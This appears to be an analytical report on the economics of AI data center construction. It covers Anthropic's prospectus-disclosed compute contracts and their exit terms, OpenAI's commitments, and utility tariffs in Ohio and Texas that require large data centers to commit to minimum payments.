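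Two of these sites are weaker evidence for the pattern. Epoch AI used chip availability to help date Fairwater Atlanta, so that site would tend to fit the pattern in any case. Epoch AI also inferred New Carlisle's June date mainly from the time since its roofs were finished, and Amazon's cloud chief did not confirm until October that the chips were running. The dates for Abilene and Colossus 2 are firmer because they rest partly on company statements. Fairwater Wisconsin uses the same generation of chips but opened six months later, so new chips were not enough by themselves.

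Local problems can also spread out the opening dates of sites that companies planned to open at about the same time. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five rival sites to pass 1 GW of total power within seven months of one another. Total power is usually 20% to 40% higher than IT power. Measured by total power, New Carlisle passed 1 GW around March 2026, Colossus 2 in June and Abilene around November, while Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus are still below it. An outsider could not tell from the opening dates alone how closely the plans had matched.

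Expansions are the most likely place to find a reaction to rivals, because a company can enlarge a site long after choosing it. Several companies did so in the first half of 2026. SpaceX added hundreds of megawatts at Colossus 2, Amazon prepared land at New Carlisle for 14 more buildings, and Microsoft replaced its original design for part of Fairwater Wisconsin with one for nine buildings. The close timing is consistent with the companies responding to each other, but also with all three responding to the same rise in demand.

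Some facts favor demand as the explanation for the buildout. Most of Project Rainier's chips were serving users rather than training models when Albergotti reported on them, and in May 2026 SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to a competitor, Anthropic. SpaceX probably wouldn't have done so if it had built the site purely to beat Anthropic, although by then it had a larger site and may have had capacity to spare. Google's construction also fits poorly with a race to own the largest site. Google has spread its capacity over more than a dozen medium-sized locations and has not had the largest site since September 2024. However, it could be racing just as hard for total capacity, which a list of the largest sites wouldn't show.

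Cheap capital is a weaker explanation for when the first sites began. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta broke ground on theirs in 2023 and 2024, but spending by the largest hyperscalers was not on course to exceed their operating cash flow until the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. As a group, they could have paid for those early sites out of income. Outside money matters more for the recent expansions and for companies without a large existing business. Meta, for example, is raising $13 billion for another data center in El Paso, according to The Next Web. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. If that is right, readily available capital lets the buildout continue at its current speed but does not determine how fast developers want to build.

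A convincing test would need an event that changed one developer's plans without affecting demand, chip supply or interest rates, such as a local government refusing a permit. If rivals then changed their own orders, they were probably reacting to that developer rather than to shared conditions. The drive-in study used differences in weather for a similar purpose. For AI sites, the test would also need the dates when developers signed contracts, which are often private, because a company may react to a rival by placing an order a year or more before anyone clears land.

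Something close to such an event happened at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW site. Microsoft evidently did not treat OpenAI's decision as a reason to slow down. But OpenAI had moved its plans rather than dropped them, so Microsoft faced no less competition than before, and a site near an existing power supply would have attracted almost any company short of capacity.

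## What the contracts oblige developers to do

Developers usually keep the terms of their compute contracts private, but Anthropic had to disclose many of its terms before its initial public offering (IPO). It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before an IPO, on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and 10. The contracts described in the filing are commitments to build. OpenAI has disclosed much less about its contracts.

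### Why the reported totals differ

The November 2 amendment put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045. The next version raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half of the total is due by the end of 2030. Earlier totals were lower, mainly because they covered fewer contracts.

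| Total | Reported in | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September | Six suppliers named in a draft prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | October | $417 billion of signed agreements, plus an estimate for chips arriving in 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | October | Nine deals in the public filing, including the same estimate |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Anthropic's own total, without deals that have no fixed price |
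| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same total, updated |

The first figure comes from a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The draft listed commitments totaling $518.2 billion, made up of $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to the chip designer Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. Reuters also reported that about 80% of the total either couldn't be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use. The first four amounts make up about 80% ($413.7 billion), so the SpaceX and AMD deals were evidently the flexible part.

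UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, a summary of a Fortune article, breaks the second figure down into $125–150 billion for extra tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI chips, and $417 billion for other agreements. The summary says Anthropic had signed those other agreements by the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports only about $55 billion in minimum purchases at that date, excluding leases, and Anthropic signed its largest cloud contracts in spring 2026.

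Tom's Hardware reached the third figure by adding up the nine deals described in the public filing. Its total mixes minimums, maximums and estimates. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic's own total leaves out another $150–175 billion in deals without fixed prices. These are probably the extra TPUs and the AMD deal, since together they come to about the same amount.

Some of the increase since September is new business. By November, Google's minimum had risen by $10 billion, Microsoft's by $13.5 billion and the SpaceX maximum by $36 billion. The earliest total also left out about $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies. With these included, the named contracts with stated amounts total about $644 billion, so they don't account for $250 billion or more of the $895.4 billion. Much of the rest is probably for data center leases, since payments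 continue until 2045 and the longest named contract ends in 2036. Anthropic has started a program called Anthropic Direct, in which outside companies provide land, power and operations while Anthropic leases the computing equipment itself.

The 80% share therefore doesn't apply to the new total. The Broadcom leases and the minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $437 billion, so Anthropic has almost no way out of at least 49% of the $895.4 billion. If the leases it hasn't described are equally strict and only the SpaceX agreement is easy to leave, that share is nearly 90%.

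### How Anthropic could leave each contract

The next table lists the contracts from hardest to easiest to leave. The terms come from Tom's Hardware, except the newer Google minimum, which comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five years per lease | Only on a default |
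| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion, but no fixed sum | Not stated | Only if AMD does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | After a breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
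| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | After a breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or reliability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | After a breach or missed delivery dates, and from $34.9 billion of it if Lambda can't lease a building in time |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The size of a contract is a poor guide to how firmly it binds. The SpaceX agreement has the third-largest headline amount in the table, but it is the easiest for either side to leave. The AMD agreement has strict cancellation terms but loose financial terms. $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract depends on a building that Lambda may not have leased yet.

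Anthropic can use most of the exits only if the supplier fails in some way. Apart from the SpaceX agreement, none of the terms in the table lets Anthropic leave because customers bought less than it expected, better chips came out, or a rival opened a larger site first. In the timing models, a commitment to build could slow a race only if it still held after a rival had gone first. The Google and Amazon minimums meet that condition.

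However, they don't fix dates in the way those models assume. Anthropic owes Amazon a minimum sum over ten years, and it could presumably reach that sum by spending heavily early or late. The minimum doesn't determine when a particular site opens, which makes it closer to the capacity commitments in Dixit's model. The dates in the Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda contracts bind the supplier. If Microsoft is late with a block of capacity, it can lose the payments for that block.

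### A missed minimum

The Amazon contract requires Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. According to Mint's *Explained*, if Anthropic spends less, it must pay the difference, called a true-up. Google's contract has the same clause. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) adds that certain adjustments and exceptions apply in both.

Suppose Anthropic uses only $85 billion of Amazon's services in those ten years. Its true-up payment is

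$110 billion − $85 billion = $25 billion.

Anthropic would then have paid $110 billion for services priced at $85 billion, or $1.29 per dollar of services used. The burden also depends on when the $25 billion difference is due. At an interest rate of 9%, paying it all at the end of the ten years would cost $10.6 billion in today's money, while paying $2.5 billion every year would cost $16 billion.

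The clause would affect Anthropic's decisions well before any true-up payment was due. As long as Anthropic expects to finish below the minimum, more capacity from Amazon is effectively free, because using another $1 billion reduces the true-up by $1 billion. Another cloud company could offer the same capacity at a 30% discount and still not win the work, because Anthropic would pay that company $700 million without reducing what it owes Amazon.

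The minimums currently look easy for Anthropic to meet. Sean calculates that they average about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, or $34 billion together. Anthropic's total compute bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $39 billion a year, although some of that went to other suppliers. If Anthropic keeps growing, it may never have to make a true-up payment.

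### How the contracts pay for the buildings

Cloud companies such as Amazon have to secure land, power and chips before they can bill for them, so a customer who must pay a minimum makes the investment much safer. Sean calculates that Anthropic's contract accounts for about 19% of the roughly $578 billion in signed future business that Amazon's cloud division reported at the end of September. Like the owner of a gas plant, a smaller company such as Nscale may need a contract before it can borrow at all.

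A supplier benefits from the promise only if it can deliver, because Anthropic pays as capacity becomes available and pays nothing for a half-finished building. A supplier can also be delayed by its own suppliers. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was running late. If Microsoft had planned to pass that capacity on to a customer like Anthropic, it could lose part of a contract because of a delay at another company's site. Microsoft's contract with the late supplier would then determine who bears the loss.

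Lenders need further reassurance because they depend for years on Anthropic's ability to pay. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Many pension funds and insurers limit how much debt of that quality they hold. Anthropic's suppliers have therefore started to back it with their own credit.

The clearest example is a $63 billion deal that Anthropic's partners announced on October 26. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company, which will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Broadcom has promised to pay the difference if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount.

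Suppose Anthropic defaults when the new company still owes its lenders $40 billion. The guaranteed level is

0.725 × $40 billion = $29 billion.

| The equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Lenders recover |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | $32 billion |
| $20 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion |
| $10 billion | $19 billion | $29 billion |

The lenders lose at most 27.5% of what they are owed, even if the equipment is worthless, provided that Broadcom can pay. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion if a default occurred with about $59 billion outstanding and the equipment had no value.

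In an earlier deal with a similar design, Apollo and Blackstone arranged roughly $36 billion of debt for another company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Augment Pulse reported in June that the debt consisted of about $31 billion of senior notes, which are repaid first, and $4.5 billion of junior notes. Broadcom supported only the senior part. As a result, the senior notes carry Broadcom's investment-grade credit rather than Anthropic's, according to Forkast.

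Broadcom takes on this risk to sell more chips. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson thinks Broadcom has to offer such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which supports some of its own large customers. The risk is greater with TPUs than with Nvidia's chips. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says fewer companies can use TPUs, so the new owner might struggle to lease them. Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, which is also when used chips would sell for the least. Broadcom would then have to pay out just as it lost a customer it expects to be its largest for compute in 2027.

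Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic part of the rent. TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026) describes a facility of up to $42 billion, about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic owes under one of its five-year TPU leases. Anthropic would borrow by issuing notes that the holder can convert into shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, it rises to 13% and the holder can convert at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost another $1.7 billion a year. Anthropic could still use the loan to pay rent when its revenue fell short, but the discounted conversion would dilute its other shareholders more.

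Two of the cloud companies also offer money that depends partly on capacity. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed capacity milestones. Google will provide up to $20 billion through 2030, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in some of Anthropic's compute contracts with other suppliers. These clauses encourage building more directly than the minimums do, because a developer that falls behind on capacity may have to wait for its next loan while it keeps paying what it owes.

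### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's headline contracts are as large as Anthropic's, but their terms are mostly secret. It has agreed to buy about $300 billion of capacity from Oracle and $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts summarized in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its costs that year were $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft.

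OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Microsoft may be as strict as Anthropic's contract with Amazon or as loose as its contract with SpaceX. That depends on whether OpenAI owes a minimum, whether it can postpone deliveries, and what happens if Oracle or Microsoft is late. Without these terms, the combined $550 billion shows outsiders only how much business the companies expect to do. Oracle has a strong interest in terms that bind OpenAI, because it has to buy the chips and arrange the buildings first, but it may not have got them.

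OpenAI's deal with Nvidia was weaker from the start. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent, one of the weakest forms of commitment, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems. This would have tied the money to capacity even more tightly than Amazon's loans to Anthropic do, at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Many news reports treated the $100 billion as settled, but the companies never signed a full agreement. In February 2026 Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, which gave OpenAI less money but left it freer to decide how much to build and when.

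OpenAI's total spending plan has changed even more. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion through 2030, and by July the figure was $856 billion.

OpenAI's planned total fell by more than half in February, partly because the new figure covered fewer years. The original plan averaged $175 billion a year, while $600 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030 averages $120 billion, so the planned annual pace fell by about a third. If the July figure covers the same five years, it averages $171 billion a year, which would mean OpenAI had nearly returned to its original pace within months.

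A company can't revise binding obligations so freely. If OpenAI had owed the full $1.4 trillion under contracts like Anthropic's with Google, it would have needed its suppliers' consent to cut the total and would probably have had to pay for that consent. Much of the $1.4 trillion was therefore probably intentions, options and expected later stages of projects. The contracts with Oracle and Microsoft could have stayed unchanged. Their combined $550 billion is nearly as much as the February plan, which suggests either that some of the payments fall after 2030 or that OpenAI intended to buy little from anyone else.

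OpenAI's total changed with its plans, so a rival that reacted to each new total would have changed course twice in 2026 without knowing whether OpenAI had signed or canceled anything. Anthropic's total also changed quickly, rising from $518 billion to $900.9 billion in six weeks, but it rose because Anthropic signed more contracts and more of its existing ones became public.

### The cost of being bound

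Anthropic buys much of its compute capacity 12 to 18 months before needing it. In early 2025 it spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 that figure had fallen to 48 cents, largely because revenue grew quickly while the cost of capacity already ordered did not. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when revenue grew by about 47% and compute costs by about 77%. When compute costs are fixed in advance, profits depend on whether sales grow faster than capacity.

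Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment. Usage-based sales made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that these customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic can't leave its compute contracts. If third-quarter revenue had been 20% lower with the same compute bill, compute would have cost 73% of revenue.

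Anthropic can pay in the short run. It had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, roughly twice what falls due in the following year, and it raised much more in its IPO. The later payments are harder to cover. If half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, about $380 billion remains for the three and a quarter years after September 2027, or nearly $117 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year, so it would have to rise by about 70% to cover these payments alone. Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). That would be more than enough, but Anthropic made the forecast while it was seeking investors.

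According to the same article, Anthropic can lose if capacity arrives late and it can't serve customers who want to pay, or if capacity arrives on time but demand falls short and it pays for idle machines. The contracts protect it much better against late capacity than against weak demand. Several release it from paying for capacity that arrives late, but only the SpaceX agreement lets it end the contract when demand falls.

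A developer that leases chips also loses out when newer chips make computing cheaper. If hardware costs fall by 25% a year, the faster of Matsuoka's two rates, a rival that signs three years later pays 42% as much for the same computing capacity, while a developer in the middle of a five-year chip lease still owes its original rent. At the slower rate of 10%, the rival pays 73% as much. Anthropic may be less exposed under a cloud minimum than under a lease, because it owes Amazon a sum of money and might be able to spend it on newer chips as Amazon installs them. The Broadcom leases are for particular equipment, so as Anthropic moves from cloud contracts to leases, it probably takes on more of the risk that its chips become outdated.

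Leasing chips and buildings separately adds another risk. A cloud company that sells finished capacity has to make sure the power, building and chips are ready at the same time. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic takes on at least part of that responsibility. If a grid connection is late, Anthropic could owe rent on chips it can't switch on, depending on when each lease starts.

Staying flexible also has drawbacks. When demand exceeds its capacity, Anthropic rents extra compute for short periods, usually at a higher price per unit, and risks finding none available. It tells investors that the supply of compute limits its growth. The company has an obvious reason to describe its largest expense as a necessity, but its willingness to rent from SpaceX, a direct competitor, fits the claim.

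### Whose opinions to discount

Most people who comment publicly on these contracts stand to gain or lose from them. Google and Amazon are among Anthropic's investors and largest suppliers, and both sell competing models. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the IPO (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). When these companies say that demand for compute is strong, they are also promoting a customer they partly own.

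Broadcom has promised to repay Anthropic's lenders if Anthropic can't, so its gains are less certain than those of a supplier that has already delivered and been paid. *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), an Observer article by corporate venture investor Veni Dhir, argues that infrastructure companies are the biggest guaranteed winners, a description that fits such a supplier better than it fits Broadcom.

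By contrast, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, compares the contracts to the telecommunications boom of 1998 to 2002 and warns that suppliers are financing their own sales, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Flags Complex Circular Financing Webs With Anthropic's Compute Liabilities*. Investors who bet against companies can profit from such warnings, but his factual point is sound, because Amazon and Google supplied about $41 billion of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by June. However, Anthropic still held nearly all of the $141 billion in cash and short-term investments at that date, so it had not yet needed suppliers' money to pay its bills.

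Observers with less at stake worry mainly about where the risk ends up. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, says supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The European Central Bank estimates that large technology companies had over $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026 and warns that these can act like debt, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

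### If a developer wants to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. If companies made such a slowdown binding, it would be a commitment to hold back. In the filing, according to thezvi, Anthropic offers to let outside evaluators work inside the company but will accept the rest of the proposal only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's commitments to build grew by hundreds of billions of dollars in the same months.

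None of the reported exit terms would release Anthropic from the contracts because it decided to slow down, alone or with its rivals. During a three-month halt in the year to September 2027, an average of about $18 billion in payments would fall due while the machines stood idle.

Halting only training could cost much less, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers. At least 66% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% went to serving paying customers. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, but rivals with newer models might take those customers during a long halt. In a slump, Anthropic would have no unmet demand to fill, and the minimum payments would make the same halt far more expensive.

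## Cases in which an obligation was added, missing or broken

A contract shows what a developer would owe if it changed its plans, but not what it would have done without the contract. Cases where the obligation changed are better evidence of the contract's effect. In Ohio, a utility began to demand long commitments from every large new data center. Anthropic entered 2026 with too little capacity under contract. In New Mexico and Texas, power delays tested a lease that the tenant couldn't end and an option that it could decline. These cases all concern commitments to build, if that includes promises to pay for electricity that a data center may never use.

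### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

In 2023 AEP Ohio, whose customers together draw about 8 to 10.5 GW at peak, stopped agreeing to new data center connections because requests had outgrown its grid. The next year it asked the state regulator for a tariff, a published set of prices and terms, that would apply only to data centers. It originally wanted data centers to pay for 90% to 95% of their projected demand for ten years, according to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*.

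Two groups then negotiated rival settlements. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and an energy group for the state's manufacturers signed one, and AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart signed the other. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio chose AEP Ohio's version and ordered the utility to lift its freeze (PUCO, 2025).

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* covers new data centers of 25 MW or more. A developer must control a specific site and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study of its request. It then has 60 days to sign two documents. One, a letter of agreement, requires it to repay the full cost of the new lines if, before the power is on, it cancels or delays by more than 12 months. The other, an electric service agreement, covers the years after the power is on. The reserved power can rise in steps for up to four years and then stays at the full level for eight. Each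 month the developer pays for at least 85% of the power it has reserved, even if it uses less, although sites below about 117 MW have a somewhat lower minimum.

Suppose a developer reserves 1 GW, takes four years to reach it and pays an invented price of $10 per kilowatt per month, or $120 million per gigawatt per year. The tariff lets it start at 50% of the full amount and rise to 65%, 80% and 90%. Its minimum bill over 12 years is

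0.85 × (0.5 + 0.65 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 8) × $120 million = $1.1 billion.

When it signs, the developer has to provide a guarantee or collateral for half of that, about $553 million. The tariff waives this requirement for companies with strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. Anthropic has a BB+ rating, so it would have to provide the collateral or find a guarantor.

The contract also lets the developer leave five years after the ramp ends by paying 36 months of minimum charges. Only 36 months of the original term remain by then, so leaving saves nothing on the minimum. The developer can ask AEP Ohio to pass up to a quarter of its reserved power to another data center but can't charge for the transfer, so it can't profit by reserving power and selling its place in line.

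A gigawatt site costs about $30 billion to build and equip, so the minimum bill in the example is less than 4% of the total. A developer with a customer and a lender can probably accept that, but one that has requested power in five places to see which connection comes first can't easily put up half a billion dollars for each.

### What the fall in requests shows

| Stage | Data center power | What the developer had to do |
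|---|---|---|
| Queue before the tariff | Over 30 GW | Express interest |
| Formal studies | 13.0 GW at 36 sites | Control a site and pay up to $100,000 |
| Signed contracts, February 2026 | 5.6 GW | Accept the minimum bills, collateral and exit terms |

The figures for studies and contracts come from AEP Ohio's letter to the regulator, reported in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. About 43% of the power remained after each step. The larger drop, of at least 17 GW, came when developers only had to pay for a study of a site they controlled. A $100,000 fee can't have stopped anyone about to spend billions, so most of that 17 GW was probably speculative, duplicated or without land.

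The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the starting figure of 30 GW. Its president says this was a speculative number for the media that AEP never used as a planning forecast (The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*). Slides from AEP, the utility's parent company, are consistent with that. *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) puts the Ohio queue at 38 GW but bases the forecast on the 13 GW of study requests, reduced to 85%. In *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026), the association also points to a separate case in which the regulator's staff found that AEP Ohio had counted some expected data center demand more than once.

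The manufacturers are right that the fall from 30 GW is weak evidence of how many real projects the tariff stopped. The freeze makes the 30 GW figure even less reliable, because requests could accumulate for two years while AEP Ohio wasn't connecting anyone new. The manufacturers aren't neutral, though, since their energy group backed the rival settlement and the association has challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court.

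Their objection doesn't affect the second drop, because developers had already named sites and paid fees for the 13 GW, and 7.4 GW of it still disappeared when they saw the contracts. A developer that rejects one utility's terms can still build in another's territory, so some of those projects may have gone elsewhere. Between late October 2025 and February 2026, the parent company's contracted new demand in Texas rose from 13 GW to about 36 GW, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). Nobody has shown that this increase includes the missing Ohio projects.

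So the tariff filtered requests, but it doesn't follow that it changed when anyone built. The clearest change in timing is that developers sign earlier. AEP says its customers now sign service agreements years ahead, where they used to sign just before a site opened. Opening dates still depend on the lines and substations, and the 12-year term starts only when those are ready.

The tariff's penalty for delays of more than 12 months gives developers a reason to finish roughly on time. A shorter queue might also mean fewer new lines are needed, so the remaining sites could get power sooner. In September 2025 AEP expected the projects under study to start drawing power in 2031, while the February letter gave start dates no later than 2030 for those that signed. This is weak evidence that the tariff sped up connections, because the projects that signed may have been in easier locations.

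The 12.2 GW of data centers that signed before the tariff, and are exempt from it for now, may allow a better test. If sites under the tariff meet their planned dates more often than the exempt ones, the obligation might be part of the reason. The comparison would still be imperfect because the earlier developers had first choice of locations.

### Texas and other states

The Texas queue has grown much larger than Ohio's ever was. It reached 410 GW in March 2026, according to Compute Law Blog, and 474 GW by August. Senate Bill 6, a law passed in 2025, required the state's utility commission to write connection rules for users of 75 MW or more, including proof of financial commitment. The Texas Legislature's text also requires a utility that accepts a qualifying payment to keep the customer's place in the queue and its reserved capacity, which protects access to the grid but does not guarantee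 an opening date.

The state's grid operator, ERCOT, planned to study the first group of large users together as Batch Zero. To take part, most had to post $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). At that rate, a 1 GW user would post $50 million, about an eleventh of the collateral in the Ohio example.

The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT's provisional sorting in September put 66.4 GW in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302.2 GW. The excluded share, about 61% of the power requested, is close to the share that dropped out in Ohio before the studies. But developers in Ohio decided whether to continue, while ERCOT applied its entry rules. The totals don't show how many of the excluded projects lacked the money and how many lacked the right documents. The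 194 GW that ERCOT accepted is still about twice the state's record demand.

The deposit that developers posted didn't bind the state. On August 3, ten days after the deadline, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. ERCOT then paused the group study and the approvals that large data centers need before they can draw power. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT must now check that Batch Zero projects are ready to build, for example by asking for a lease or deed and permits. As of November 28, there was no public notice that the pause on connections had ended. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) notes that ERCOT had expected to publish its transmission plan for the group in fall 2027. The pause may delay that plan.

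Texas has not yet reached the stage that removed the last 7.4 GW in Ohio. In November the commission's staff published a draft contract that would charge customers the full cost of their connection facilities and base a minimum bill on their contracted peak. If the commission adopts it, the number of developers willing to sign will be a better measure of real demand than the queue.

Similar terms are spreading. Utility Dive summarizes a 2026 review of 55 tariffs for large users by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle Group. Tariffs proposed before 2025 had an average minimum term of five years, compared with 12 years for those proposed later. Minimum terms range from five years at Entergy Louisiana to a proposed 20 years at El Paso Electric. Exit fees and upfront payments for studies are also becoming more common.

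Because utilities adopted these tariffs at different times, researchers could compare similar sites in neighboring territories before and after one utility changed its terms, instead of relying on Ohio alone. They would need to follow each project across state lines to avoid counting a data center that moved as one that a tariff had stopped.

### Anthropic's missing capacity

Anthropic secured too little compute in 2025 for the customers it had in 2026. A developer has to order capacity a year or two before it knows its revenue, and the range of possible revenues widens the further ahead it looks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this problem a "cone of uncertainty" at a New York Times conference in December 2025.

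Ordering too little can be sensible at the time. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $1 if a developer orders it early and brings in $2 if customers want it. If they don't, the developer loses the $1. Suppose also that it could rent the same unit at the last minute for $1.60. Ordering early then saves only 60 cents when demand is strong, so it pays only if the chance of strong demand is above

1 / (1 + 0.6) = 62.5%.

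If a developer could rent no compute at the last minute, ordering early would save the whole $1 profit, and a 50% chance would be enough to justify it. A developer that expects plenty of compute to rent will therefore commit to less, and will regret this if its rivals' demand surges when its own does.

Anthropic spent much of 2026 catching up on compute, signing large cloud contracts in the spring and renting Colossus 1 in May. If the rent covers only that site, Anthropic pays about $10 billion a year more than it would at $2.40 per chip-hour. It may be paying part of that difference for an agreement that it will soon be able to leave at short notice.

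On August 25 Anthropic signed with Nscale, a British company that rents out AI capacity. When Nscale filed for its IPO the next month, it had no binding financing for its site in West Virginia, according to Infobae's *Microsoft rechazó duplicar su contrato con Nscale* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The site also faces construction delays and local opposition. Anthropic can cancel that part of the contract without penalty if Nscale is late, but the two companies are discussing a second, 460 MW data center on the same campus. A buyer with more time might have insisted on a supplier that already had financing. Or Anthropic may want so much capacity that it would have signed with Nscale even if it had more time.

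The shortage had no clear effect on when anyone built capacity. SpaceX had finished Colossus 1 long before Anthropic needed it, so the rental changed who used the site, not when it opened. Earlier orders from Anthropic might have led suppliers to build more by 2026, but with memory and turbines scarce, they might also have taken capacity from other buyers. The case shows that a missing commitment can be expensive for one developer. Anthropic ran short partly because it grew faster than it expected, so the case is less useful for judging the effect on the whole industry.

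### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a data center campus near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, that will supply OpenAI with compute. Oracle is the tenant. Stack Infrastructure, which belongs to the investment firm Blue Owl, is building the campus, and a separate company, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, is responsible for the power plant. The partners planned to open the campus in 2028.

The project's first setback was to its power plan. *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the state's land commissioner refused in March 2026, and again in July, to let a gas pipeline for the project cross state land. The developers had by then replaced two planned gas plants with fuel cells, but the fuel cells also run on gas and need an air quality permit. In a scheduling meeting that summer, a lawyer for Yucca said her client would lose $325 million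 a month from November if the permit was late, according to Source New Mexico's *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center’s air quality permit application rescheduled* (2026). She was arguing for an earlier hearing, so the figure may be too high.

In September Oracle sent Blue Owl a force majeure notice, which a company uses when events outside its control stop it from meeting an obligation. The notice extends the period in which Oracle pays a lower, development-stage rent, according to Reuters' *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data center project over power delays*. Blue Owl will still collect the higher rent for the full planned number of years, starting later. A source told Reuters that Oracle can't end the lease under any circumstances and that securing the power is Oracle's job.

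The same source gave figures for what Blue Owl loses by waiting. It has about $3 billion of its own money in the project and earns 9% on it during development, against about 11% after completion. A year's delay therefore costs Blue Owl

(11% − 9%) × $3 billion = $60 million.

That is small for a project with a reported $18 billion in bank loans. Oracle is paying the debt costs in the meantime.

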